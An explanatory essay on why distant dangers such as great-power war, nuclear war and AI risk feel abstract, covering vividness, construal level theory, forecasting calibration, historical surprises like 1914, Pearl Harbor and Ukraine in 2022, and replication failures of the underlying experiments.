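# Abstraction and concreteness in anticipating future catastrophes: why distant dangers feel less real than they are

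## What does it mean for a future danger to seem abstract or unreal?

Many people who accept that a catastrophe may well happen do not worry about it or prepare for it. Psychologists documented this gap at length during the Cold War, when the catastrophe was nuclear war, and people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now describe it in themselves. A common explanation is that distant dangers are abstract, meaning that people think of them as a phrase or a statistic rather than as something that would happen on a particular day to particular people. If so, thinking about these dangers concretely might make people's judgements more accurate, or it might only frighten them. The question of which effect to expect has no clear answer until one separates the several things that "abstract" and "unreal" can mean.

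The same danger can be described in a general sentence, such as "There will be a war between great powers this century", or through an invented chain of events. In one such chain, the Chinese coastguard boards a tanker bound for the Taiwanese port of Kaohsiung on 3 March 2034. Four days later, an American destroyer escorting the next tanker collides with a coastguard cutter, and 31 sailors drown. Beijing closes the strait to foreign warships on 12 March, and Washington sends two aircraft carriers. On 2 April, Chinese missiles hit the American air base at Kadena, on Okinawa, and by evening the two countries are at war.

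The chain is one of thousands of ways the general sentence could come true, so it cannot be more likely than the general sentence. Psychologists call the mistake of rating it more likely the conjunction fallacy. The chain is more concrete because it specifies who does what, where, when and by which steps.

### Concreteness, vividness and closeness

The chain is concrete but rather dry, like a military briefing. Concreteness is different from vividness, which is how strongly a description calls up images and feelings. A sentence about burning cities and ash falling on playgrounds is vivid, but it includes no country, date or cause.

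Detail and vividness often go together. Tooming and Miyazono (2020), in *Vividness as a natural kind*, argue from research on mental imagery that vivid images tend to be more detailed, clearer, more intense and more like actual perception, but that none of these features defines vividness. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Sawczak and colleagues (2019) in which participants read about a person and then imagined helping them. Participants who imagined this more vividly were more willing to help, and the amount of detail in the imagined scene did not account for this. The psychologist David Marks goes further in *I Am Conscious, Therefore, I Am*, defining vividness as clarity plus liveliness, independent of detail. His example is a red flag in the wind, which needs only colour, movement and a clear outline to be vivid.

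Much of the literature on persuasion treats these properties as one. In an influential 1980 definition, Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross counted a message as vivid if it was emotionally interesting, concrete and imagery-provoking, and close to its audience in sensory, temporal or spatial terms. An experimenter who changes all of these at once cannot tell which change had the effect. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda, repeats another objection, that emotional interest and imagery are effects of a message on its audience, not features of the message. The study therefore defines vividness as specificity about people, actions, contexts and outcomes, which is the same as concreteness. But its example, taken from an earlier experiment, contrasts "an increase in the probability of an accident" with "a high risk of bloody, bone-crushing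 accidents", and the second wording is gorier without being more specific about who crashes or where.

Psychological closeness is also a separate quality. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), Trope and Liberman measure its opposite, psychological distance, from the self in the here and now. An event can be distant in time, space, social relation or likelihood. According to their construal level theory, distance makes people think more abstractly, and thinking abstractly makes events feel more distant. Moving the tanker, the collision and the missiles to 2094 leaves the chain of events just as concrete but makes it feel much further off to most readers.

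How far off an event feels also depends on more than its date. Van Boven, Kane and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling Close*, assigned fifty students either to dance alone in front of an audience or to watch, with the dancing due to start in fifteen minutes. The event felt closer to those who had to dance. In another experiment, forty students described an embarrassing moment from their past. Half wrote so that a reader would feel the embarrassment too, and the rest wrote in flat, factual terms. The moment felt closer to the emotional group, which averaged 4.90 on a 10-point scale of felt distance, compared with 6.66 for the neutral group.

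Psychologists express such a gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Here the difference is 1.76 points and the standard deviation is about 2.08, so d is about 0.85, which is large by the usual convention. With only forty students, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5.

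Van Boven and colleagues tested whether the emotional writing had simply made the students think more concretely. They gave the same task to sixty other students and asked how far they had thought about concrete details as opposed to the event's broader meaning. The two groups did not differ significantly. A sample of sixty can easily miss a modest effect, but the emotional group leaned slightly towards broader meaning, the opposite of what we would expect if emotional writing made people think more concretely. So an event can come to feel closer without a measurable increase in concreteness, at least when the event is personal and students report on their own thinking.

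### Probability, feeling and action

People can respond to a danger by estimating its probability, by feeling that it is near or far, and by acting or spending money to prevent it. These responses may not match. For example, a nervous flyer may know the precise odds of a crash and still be afraid during the flight.

People can believe that a catastrophe has a substantial chance of killing them and still give it little thought. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than fifty studies, mostly of American adults. Residents of Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one-third on average, and a sample in Chicago put it at one-half. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Fiske observed that, taken together, these answers implied about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear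 attack. Most people would be very upset by a cancer diagnosis with those odds, yet the typical adult seldom worried about nuclear war. Fiske also concluded that "Most people do nothing." They wrote no letters to their representatives, gave no money and signed no petitions, although 77 per cent favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear arms.

Fiske also found that people's descriptions of a nuclear war in a telephone survey contained about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete. This is only weak evidence that abstraction explains the gap. As Fiske recognised, a telephone interview may itself bring out general answers. This kind of survey also doesn't show that abstract images caused the lack of worry.

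Researchers still use Fiske's division. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) maps 256 articles published since the Cold War. It classes the perceived likelihood of nuclear war as a belief, worry as a feeling, and donating or writing to representatives as actions. Worry is not quite the same as felt closeness, because a person may feel that a war is very near and be resigned to it. But the embarrassment experiment suggests that strong emotion and felt closeness tend to rise together, which is one reason writers often treat them as the same thing.

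The complaint that people "underweight" a danger means something different for each response. When the response is a probability estimate, it means that the estimate is lower than the evidence supports, which is a factual claim that someone could in principle check.

No such standard exists for feelings, because no rating on a scale of closeness is the correct one. The complaint has to be that a person feels less about this danger than about another with similar odds and similar harm. Fiske's comparison of nuclear war with cancer is an argument of this kind. It shows that people's feelings are inconsistent, but not whether they fear nuclear war too little or cancer too much.

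The standard for judging a person's actions is what her own beliefs and values imply. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a flood that would cost her $100,000, and that a $500 barrier would halve that chance. The barrier would save her $5,000 on average, so refusing to buy it is inconsistent with her own estimate. If the barrier would not hold back the water, it makes sense not to buy it, however likely the flood. In the case of nuclear war, Fiske found no evidence that people expected their political activity to have any effect, and noted that on any issue, most people do little in politics beyond voting. Their inaction is therefore weak evidence that they did not really believe their own estimates.

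### How anyone could tell that a probability is wrong

Checking a stated probability takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who says "10%" about 100 different events is well calibrated if about 10 of them happen. She has underestimated the risk if 25 happen and overestimated it if only 2 do. Luck will shift the count somewhat. If the events are independent, anything from 7 to 13 is unremarkable, and only a count below 4 or above 16 should raise real suspicion.

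Good calibration is not sufficient, though. A forecaster who knew only that a tenth of such events happen could say "10%" every time, and she would be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone to decide which of the hundred to prepare for. Forecasting researchers therefore also use the Brier score, which measures the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used a version that counts both possible outcomes, so that 0 is the best score and 2 the worst. A forecast of 90% implies 10% for the event's not happening. If the event happens, the score is

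(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02,

and if it does not happen, the score is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Confident mistakes are thus very expensive, and forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is 90%, a forecaster who says so will average 0.18 over many such questions, while one who rounds up to 100% will average 0.20. (Many authors count only one of the two squares, which halves every score.)

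None of this works for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a great-power war before the end of 2100 and another gives 1%. If no such war occurs, they score 0.02 and 0.0002. Both scores are excellent, but they don't show which forecaster judged better, because an event with a true chance of 10% fails to occur nine times out of ten. If the war comes, they score 1.62 and 1.96, which are both very bad. In either case the scores come far too late to be useful, and after the worst disasters there might be nobody left to calculate them. The tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied avoided these problems by asking about near events, with questions that stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most.

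One remaining indirect check is how well a person forecasts nearer events. Mellers and colleagues put the top 2 per cent of forecasters from the tournament's first year into elite teams. These forecasters stayed well ahead of everyone else in the second year, which suggests skill rather than luck. It is less clear how far into the future that skill reaches. Even their scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.25 on forecasts from the first week of a question and 0.07 on forecasts from the last. If accuracy falls that much over a few months, a good record on such questions gives only modest support to a judgement about the year 2100.

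We can check whether someone's forecasts are consistent without waiting to see what happens. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a great-power war before 2050 and an 8% chance to one before 2100 has made a mistake. It is also a mistake to give a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and Mellers and colleagues warned some of their forecasters about this error in training. But a set of forecasts can be consistent even if every probability in it is too low.

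The last check is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. Over the past few centuries, great powers have gone to war with one another roughly twice a century, or about 2% a year. If that rate still held, the chance of at least one such war from 2027 to the end of 2100 would be 1 − 0.98⁷⁴, or about 78%. But great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, and some scholars think that nuclear weapons and trade have permanently lowered the rate. We can't tell from the record alone, because even at a steady 2% a year there would be about a 23% chance of going 73 years without such a war. A base rate is only a starting point, and people can reasonably disagree about which past cases are comparable, but anyone who answers "10%" should be able to explain what has changed.

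### Correction or exaggeration

In a 2023 essay on AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he found the argument for the danger strong, but the danger did not feel real to him. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured flames and charred cities, but for AI he had only a vague notion of "nano-bots". At first he took his lack of alarm as a reason to doubt the argument, but he later gave it less weight. He quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace: "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world." On her account, the Second World War was abstract in 1935 only because it had not happened yet. On this view, a concrete picture supplies something that a general statement of the danger leaves out, and forming one will correct an estimate that was too low.

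Carlsmith also concedes that any sufficiently concrete image of an unfamiliar future is predictably wrong. The war over the tanker will almost certainly not happen as written. Readers may become more worried only because they can now easily picture one version of the war, without having learned anything about how likely war is. In that case, the description has led them to overestimate the risk. Under both accounts, someone who reads the chain will raise their estimate, say from 5% to 15%, so the rise alone is not evidence for either.

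## Did people believe past wars and technological changes were coming?

We can check whether people underestimate distant dangers by looking at past dangers whose outcomes we know. For each case, we need to ask who received a warning, how likely they thought the danger was, and what they did about it. A government that fails to prepare for an attack may never have thought of it, may have disbelieved a warning, or may have believed the warning and done nothing. These failures look much the same afterwards, but only the last matches the gap that Fiske described among Americans who expected a nuclear war.

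### Investors in 1914

Opinion polls did not exist in 1914, so the historian Niall Ferguson used bond prices to work out what people expected. A government bond pays a fixed sum each year. Investors who fear that a war will lead to default or inflation pay less for the bond, so its yield (the annual payment divided by the price) rises. In *Political risk and the international bond market*, Ferguson (2006) combined prices from London, then the world's largest financial market, with commentary from the financial press. Political events appeared to move the market much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. He thought the growing separation of national bond markets explained this better than the gold standard or healthier public finances, but it could not explain why investors in London were so slow to see the risk in 1914.

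*Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) gives yields, in per cent a year, for the last weeks of peace. Archduke Franz Ferdinand died in Sarajevo on 28 June, and Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum on 23 July.

| Government bonds | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| France | 3.59 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
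| Germany | 3.90 | 3.95 | 4.11 |

The day after the ultimatum, the British yield was the same as before the assassination. What this implies about investors' expectations depends on how much they thought a war would cost them. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, cites an 1899 estimate by the Warsaw financier Jan (or Ivan) Bloch that war would immediately cut the price of securities by 25 to 50 per cent. If investors agreed, and over those four weeks came to think war ten percentage points more likely, prices should have fallen by a tenth of that loss, or 2.5 to 5 per cent, and the British yield should have risen to between 3.42 and 3.51 per cent.

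But investors may have expected a smaller loss on British bonds, which had fallen only about 9 per cent by the end of 1914. If they feared a loss of that size, thinking war ten percentage points more likely would have raised the yield to only 3.36 per cent, within its ordinary range that summer. The prices are therefore strong evidence against a general belief that war was coming, but they don't rule out a modest increase in worry.

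Private letters also point to disbelief. Ferguson (2020), in *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos*, quotes Lord Rothschild, among the best-informed bankers in London, who on 23 July expected a settlement "without appeal to arms". The economist John Maynard Keynes bought shares on the assumption that Russia and Germany would stay out. But the banker Max Warburg, in Hamburg, began selling immediately after the assassination. Ferguson thinks people in Hamburg were alarmed early because officials there had received hints of war, including the Kaiser's request on 18 July that the shipping magnate Albert Ballin be told about a possible mobilisation. Ordinary people had no such hints, and when France's education minister asked schoolteachers how people had reacted to mobilisation, the most common answer from more than 300 communes in the Charente was "stupefaction".

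A detailed forecast of the First World War was available years before it began. Bloch's six-volume *The Future of War* (1898) explained how modern rifles and artillery would make attacks across open ground suicidal and force armies into trenches. He expected a long stalemate ending in famine and revolution. Much of this came true. But Bloch concluded that large-scale war had no future, because it would end in "the bankruptcy of nations". Seeing the consequences so clearly made it harder for him to believe that a government would choose them.

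In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), the philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that war had seemed to him both probable and impossible until the day it came in August 1914. When he read the headline that Germany had declared war, he marvelled at how easily the event had passed from the abstract to the concrete. Jean-Pierre Dupuy later built a philosophy of catastrophe around this passage. No other account of 1914 comes as close to describing belief in a danger that doesn't feel real, but Bergson was writing from memory eighteen years later.

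It is also unclear whether the investors made a mistake. In 2008 Ferguson argued that the war cannot have been highly probable, because more contemporaries would then have seen it coming. By 2020 he was blaming "a failure to internalize the warnings". The first view implies that investors judged the evidence sensibly and were unlucky, while the second implies that they underestimated a risk they had good reason to take seriously. Bond prices can't settle this, because they reflect what investors believed, not whether those beliefs were reasonable.

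### Pearl Harbor

In late 1941, American officials expected a war. On 27 November the Navy Department sent its commanders what it called "a war warning" (reproduced in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*). The department predicted a Japanese attack within days, against the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula, or possibly Borneo. Ten days later, Japanese aircraft bombed the American fleet in Hawaii.

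American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and in *Pearl Harbor* the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) asked why this had not helped. She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. According to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, she stressed that no person or agency ever held all the signals at one time. The few officials who saw the decoded messages saw them only briefly, and each assumed the others had understood them the same way. Reports from Europe competed for attention, Japan used deception, and commanders had already gone through alerts in June, July and October of that year. Analysts also paid more attention to signals that fitted their expectations.

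The economist Thomas Schelling put more weight on what planners had failed to imagine. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted at length in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility they have not considered looks strange to them, so they judge it unlikely and never consider it.

Schelling also pointed to an error of probability. The raid on Hawaii was a long shot for Japan, but so was going to war with the United States at all. If officials had put the chance of war at 20%, and the chance of a raid on Hawaii if war came at 25%, the overall chance of a raid would have been 5%. By late November they thought war almost certain, so the chance of a raid should have risen to nearly 25%. An official who still put it at 5% would have failed to account for the higher chance of war.

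Schelling's account fits Washington better than Hawaii. In March 1941 two American commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, wrote in a report that an air attack from carriers was the most likely and most dangerous threat to the island, and that a dawn raid might achieve complete surprise. This concrete and largely correct scenario did not reach the estimates that officials were using eight months later. In *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article from the CIA's journal, Northridge blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking instead.

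The commanders did respond to the warning. The Army's general in Hawaii took precautions against sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them easily, which also made them easy for Japanese pilots to hit. Schelling complained that public debate and budget hearings concentrate on "a few vivid and oversimplified dangers". If he was right, making the expected attack more vivid would only have drawn more attention to the Philippines.

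### Ukraine in early 2022

The American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine were public and unusually specific. When RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) opened on 10 December 2021, forecasters could already read about an American intelligence report on Russian plans for an attack with 175,000 troops as early as the new year. On 17 February 2022, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the United Nations Security Council to expect an invented pretext, then missiles and cyberattacks, then tanks advancing on targets that included Kyiv. President Biden said the next day that he was convinced Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russian forces crossed the border on 24 February.

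The forecasting platform Metaculus combines probabilities posted by members of the public. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) shows that their combined estimate of the chance of an invasion in 2022 rose steadily. Polls of Ukrainians did not show the same steady rise. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asked whether the Russian build-up posed a real threat of invasion that winter or spring, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Nearly half of Ukrainians perceive Russian military buildup on border* (2022) gives the results for December and January. Two other polls followed in February, one by the Gorshenin Institute, reported in Interfax's *Over 60% of Ukrainians do not believe in Russian invasion*, and one by Rating Group, reported in its *Dynamics of military threat assessment (February 16-17, 2022)* (2022).

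| Date | Metaculus forecast | Ukrainian polls |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December | 35% | 49% saw a real threat of invasion, 41% did not |
| 18–21 January | 52% | 48% saw a real threat of invasion, 39% did not |
| 2–14 February | 65% (on the 12th) | 20% expected a large-scale invasion, 62.5% did not |
| 16–19 February | 75% (on the 19th) | 19% rated the probability high, 33% medium, 20% low; 25% saw no threat |

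The polls asked different questions, so the fall from 48 to 20 per cent does not mean that Ukrainians grew calmer. Someone who thought an invasion had a 30 per cent chance could tell one pollster that the threat was real and another that no invasion would come. Comparisons within a single pollster's work are safer. Interfax's *Total of 64% of Ukrainians confident Ukraine can repel Russian attack* (2022) reports that the share rating the probability high had dropped from 28 to 19 per cent in a few days. UNIAN's *Ukrainians assess likelihood of full-scale ground invasion by Russian forces* gives that share as 22 per cent in an earlier Rating poll, taken during the short period of martial law in late 2018, long before the build-up.

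People had reasons to doubt in mid-February that Russia would invade. Russia had just announced that some troops were going home, and several newspapers had named 16 February as the day of the attack, but no attack came that day. A precise date makes a warning more concrete, but it also gives people a reason to dismiss the warning when nothing happens on that date. DW reported that the Ukrainian government told its citizens the threat was real but that it expected no invasion soon, and President Zelensky had complained in January that talk of imminent war was damaging the economy.

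European governments were divided. Britain shared the American view. The head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French analysts had expected the losses from conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began. Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, later admitted that officials in Brussels had been reluctant to believe the Americans. The French argument closely resembles Bloch's. The French were right that Russia would suffer enormous losses, but Putin either did not expect them or did not mind them.

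Metaculus predicted the invasion better than these governments did, although this was one question and the platform reported its own success. Forecasters did less well on what came next. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), written after the invasion began, reports that they gave a 71% chance that at least three of six large Ukrainian cities would fall by 1 June, but only Kherson and Mariupol fell. Forecasts of 71% should fail 29% of the time, so this proves little, but 64% of Ukrainians in the February Rating poll had been confident of repelling an attack.

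Some people also prepared without expecting the worst. The Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *No to Russia's Aggression* (2022) found that 14 per cent of Ukrainians were willing to join volunteer forces if Russia invaded again, five points more than in December. The share who expected an invasion did not appear to rise over roughly the same weeks.

### Nuclear energy in 1933

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to say so, because the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. Physicists fired protons at atomic nuclei, and nearly all the protons missed.

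Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in *The Times*. He later said that he thought of a way round the problem soon afterwards, while crossing a street. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would double at each step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

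Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work. The candidates he tried failed, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to give up the patent. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first chemical evidence that uranium nuclei split.

Rutherford was missing a fact about uranium that nobody knew in 1933, and imagination could not have supplied it. H. G. Wells had already imagined atomic bombs destroying cities in *The World Set Free* (1914), which Szilard read in 1932. Szilard could not learn from the novel whether a chain reaction was possible, but he later said that because of Wells he knew what one would mean, and that this was why he wanted the patent kept secret. The vivid story seems to have affected what Szilard did about the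 danger more than how likely he thought it was.

### Wars that did not come

People have also imagined, in great detail, wars that never happened. In May 1871, soon after Prussia and its German allies defeated France, the British officer George Chesney published "The Battle of Dorking", in which a veteran tells his grandchildren how German-speaking invaders landed, beat the British army in Surrey and ended the empire. The story sold so well that the Prime Minister, William Gladstone, made a speech against alarmism. Writers imitated it for the next forty years, changing the enemy to suit the politics of the day. In 1894 William Le Queux wrote of a French and Russian invasion in which Germany came to Britain's aid, and by 1906 his invaders were German.

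The invasions in these novels never happened, but Britain did go to war with Germany in 1914, in Belgium and France. Readers were therefore right if the novels merely made them think an Anglo-German war more likely, but wrong if they came to fear a German landing. Ferguson mentions one such novel, with Berlin-style cafeterias on a renamed "Regentstrasse", as evidence that people in 1914 knew a great war was possible. Although these stories had circulated for decades, the war still took London's investors by surprise.

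The American surveys of the 1980s are harder to count as failed predictions. Fiske's Pittsburgh respondents thought nuclear war had a one-in-three chance, and about forty years have passed without one. If we assume they had 45 years left to live, their estimate works out at about 0.9% a year, which gives a 70% chance of no nuclear war in the first forty years. Even the Chicago sample's estimate of one-half gives a 54% chance. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore only slight evidence that either group was too pessimistic.

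Higher estimates are easier to test. In 2008 Ferguson cited the physicist Richard Garwin, who put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year, and the nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn, who put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack at 29% over ten years. At Garwin's rate, the chance of reaching 2026 without an explosion would have been under 2%, and at Bunn's rate, the chance of reaching it without an attack would have been 54%. Garwin's figure was therefore probably much too high, at least for the years since 2008, while Bunn's remains plausible. Such warnings may also have lowered the risk by leading governments to guard nuclear material better.

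### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Historians know how events turned out, and this distorts their judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in a 1975 experiment about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of his participants knew anything about. Everyone read the same short account of how the war began. Fischhoff then told some participants nothing more and told each of the others that one of four possible outcomes had really happened, varying which one. All of them then estimated the probability of each outcome. Participants told that the British had won gave that result a probability of well over half, compared with about a third among those told no outcome. Those told of a different outcome gave that one a higher probability too.

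In further experiments, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as other students who didn't know it would. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. This is hindsight bias, and people do not notice it in themselves. Wohlstetter had already seen something similar in histories of Pearl Harbor. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), she observed that people forget the noise first, which makes the signals look much clearer than they were.

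Ukrainian polls may show a recent case of hindsight bias. KIIS asked whether the state had prepared adequately for the invasion of February 2022. The share who answered no rose from 52 per cent in May 2022 to 81 per cent in February 2025, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The vast majority of Ukrainians believe that preparations for the invasion are insufficient* (2025). The preparations could not have changed between the two polls, but Ukrainians may have learned more about them or lost patience with their government after three years of war, so hindsight bias is only one possible explanation.

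Even a historian with no hindsight bias could go wrong by choosing cases according to how they turned out. Suppose 100 international crises each have a 20% chance of ending in war, and experts estimate 20% every time. The experts are perfectly calibrated, and about 20 wars follow. A historian who studies only those wars will find that the experts thought each one unlikely, and may well call them complacent, while one who studies only the other 80 crises will find experts repeatedly worrying about wars that never came.

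Books about 1914 and Pearl Harbor study cases in which war came. To judge the officials of December 1941 fairly, we would also have to count the alerts of June, July and October and every other warning they rightly set aside. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct, since an attacker who learns that the target is ready may call off the attack.

### Ignorance, disbelief and inaction

Rutherford was wrong out of ignorance, because nobody yet knew the decisive fact. The investors of 1914 and the doubters of 2022 had heard that war was possible, but most of them did not believe it. Pearl Harbor falls between the two, because officials expected war and prepared for it, but those in Washington did not expect it to begin in Hawaii. The American public of the 1980s is the only clear case of people who thought a catastrophe likely and did not act, and that catastrophe has not happened. In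 most of the famous surprises, people failed to feel the danger because they did not think it likely, so these cases are poor examples of the gap between belief and feeling.

Abstract thinking might have caused the disbelief, but other explanations fit each case at least as well, such as earlier false alarms, secrecy, or the assumption that a rational government would not start a ruinous war. In several cases, people disbelieved detailed, concrete warnings. Bloch spent six volumes describing the war he expected, and Blinken listed the steps of the invasion a week before it began.

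People closer to a danger do not always find it more believable, either. In Rating's February 2022 poll, 42 per cent of people in eastern Ukraine saw no threat of a full-scale invasion, compared with 14 per cent in the west. The east borders Russia and had seen fighting since 2014, so if nearness were enough to make a danger believable, we would expect the reverse. Political sympathies, Russian television or eight years of getting used to a smaller war could each explain the difference.

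The historical record also lacks the data needed to separate these causes. Nobody surveyed investors in 1914 about whether they pictured the war as trenches and bank failures or only as "a European war". Nor did anyone run an experiment that got a random half of them to picture it in detail and then compared what the two groups sold.

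## Do people think about distant events more abstractly, and does that lower their estimates?

Psychologists have run randomized experiments, which the historical record lacks, but only on small events such as a camping trip or a move to a new flat. They randomly assigned some participants to treat the event as distant or to think abstractly. Many of these experiments tested construal level theory, the best-known account of why distant dangers feel unreal. For about twenty years the results seemed to support the theory strongly. More recent replications with far more participants have mostly found small effects or none, and psychologists disagree about why.

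### The theory, step by step

The theory's four kinds of distance (time, space, social relation and likelihood) all take an event out of a person's direct experience. For a reader in Ohio, a war over Taiwan in 2060 is distant in all four ways.

As Wakslak, Trope and colleagues explain in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (2006), people know much more about what they are living through than about anything else, so they get used to thinking of distant events in terms of a few general features. They keep this habit even when they know as much about distant events as about near ones. For example, people think of a house move next year as "a fresh start", but they think of a move tomorrow in terms of boxes, tape and where to park the van.

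According to the theory, distance makes people think more abstractly, and thinking abstractly makes events seem more distant. Unlikelihood counts as a kind of distance, so abstract thinking should also make an event seem less likely. Suppose someone thinks of the war in 2060 only as "great-power conflict". The theory implies that thinking of it so vaguely makes the war seem remote, so she judges it less likely, which leads her to think about it even more vaguely.

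This explanation holds only if distance makes people think more abstractly and abstract thinking lowers their probability estimates. Either claim could be true without the other.

Distance might also lower estimates for reasons other than abstraction. Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, told 28 students on the American east coast about two friends who owned cats. One cat had a blood protein found in 85% of cats, and the other had a protein found in 15%. Nothing in the story linked either protein to a place, but 71% of the students gave the rare protein to the cat 3,000 miles away and the common one to the cat 3 miles away. If the students had been guessing, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 4% of the time. They seem to have matched unlikely things with faraway places, which Wakslak could show without measuring how abstractly they were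 thinking.

The economist Robin Hanson brought the theory to a wider audience on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, as a contrast between "near" and "far" thinking. In near mode, he says, people attend to practical details and constraints, and in far mode they attend to ideals, broad categories and simple theories. He argues that people mostly think about the future in far mode, and so use it to express their values instead of asking what will happen. This goes well beyond the claim about probabilities. Someone relying on a simple theory could be too confident that a catastrophe is coming, or could just as easily dismiss it. Hanson took the contrast from the published experiments, so any doubts about them apply to his version too.

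### The original experiments on distance

In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 participants to imagine doing 19 everyday activities, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and a more abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined doing the activities next year chose the abstract description more often. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), and calculated an effect size of 0.92 from the original study's figures. With an effect that large, a random person from the next-year group would have a more abstract score than a random person from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time. But with only 32 participants, the true effect size could plausibly have been anywhere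 from 0.18 to 1.66.

Wakslak and colleagues then tested whether unlikely events have the same effect as distant ones. In the first of seven experiments, 95 students at New York University imagined four plans, one of them a camping trip. Half the students read that there was a 95% chance of sun, so the trip would almost certainly go ahead, and half read that there was a 95% chance of rain, so it almost certainly would not. The students then sorted 38 objects, including a tent, an axe and some marshmallows, into as many groups as they liked. Those who thought the plans would probably fall through used fewer, broader groups.

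In another of the experiments, participants watched a video of a woman doing a task that they had either a 5% or a 95% chance of having to do later. They pressed a key whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. Those with the 5% chance divided her behaviour into fewer actions. This could be because people take less care over something they will probably never have to do, so in some of the experiments the researchers measured attentiveness or used tests on which effort should not have mattered.

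All seven experiments gave the predicted result. In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues averaged the results of published and unpublished studies of the theory in a meta-analysis, and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. But only eight of the 310 effects they averaged concerned likelihood, and seven of those came from Wakslak and her colleagues' paper.

### Repeating the experiments with more people

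Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, in *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (2020), repeated two of the seven likelihood experiments in Sweden. For the video experiment, they recruited 120 people and analysed results from 115, compared with 20 in the original. The original team no longer had the video, so Calderon's team filmed a new one, which one of the original researchers confirmed was very similar. Participants with a 5% chance of doing the task divided the video into 6.8 actions on average, and those with a 95% chance divided it into 6.1. This small difference was opposite to the prediction and could easily have been chance. The second repeat, with 120 people and two tests of visual perception, found no effect either.

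Calderon and colleagues also examined the p-values of the original seven experiments. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect, and journals have traditionally expected it to be below 0.05. When an effect is real and samples are adequate, most p-values are far below 0.05. All seven of these were below 0.05, but five were between 0.025 and 0.05. This pattern suggests that other results went unreported or that researchers tried several analyses until one produced a p-value below 0.05.

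Small samples make this problem much worse. If Liberman and Trope split their 32 participants evenly, they needed to observe an effect size of about 0.72 to reach significance. If the true effect was 0.08, most teams repeating their experiment would find no significant effect and might never publish, and any team that found one would have overestimated it at least ninefold. Averaging only the published results in a meta-analysis would then produce a large effect.

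Maximilian Maier and colleagues, in a 2024 preprint that Calderon and colleagues summarise, used the data from the 2015 meta-analysis to estimate what the average effect of distance on abstraction would have been without selective publication. The corrected effect was close to zero. They also found far more positive results than experiments of this size should have produced.

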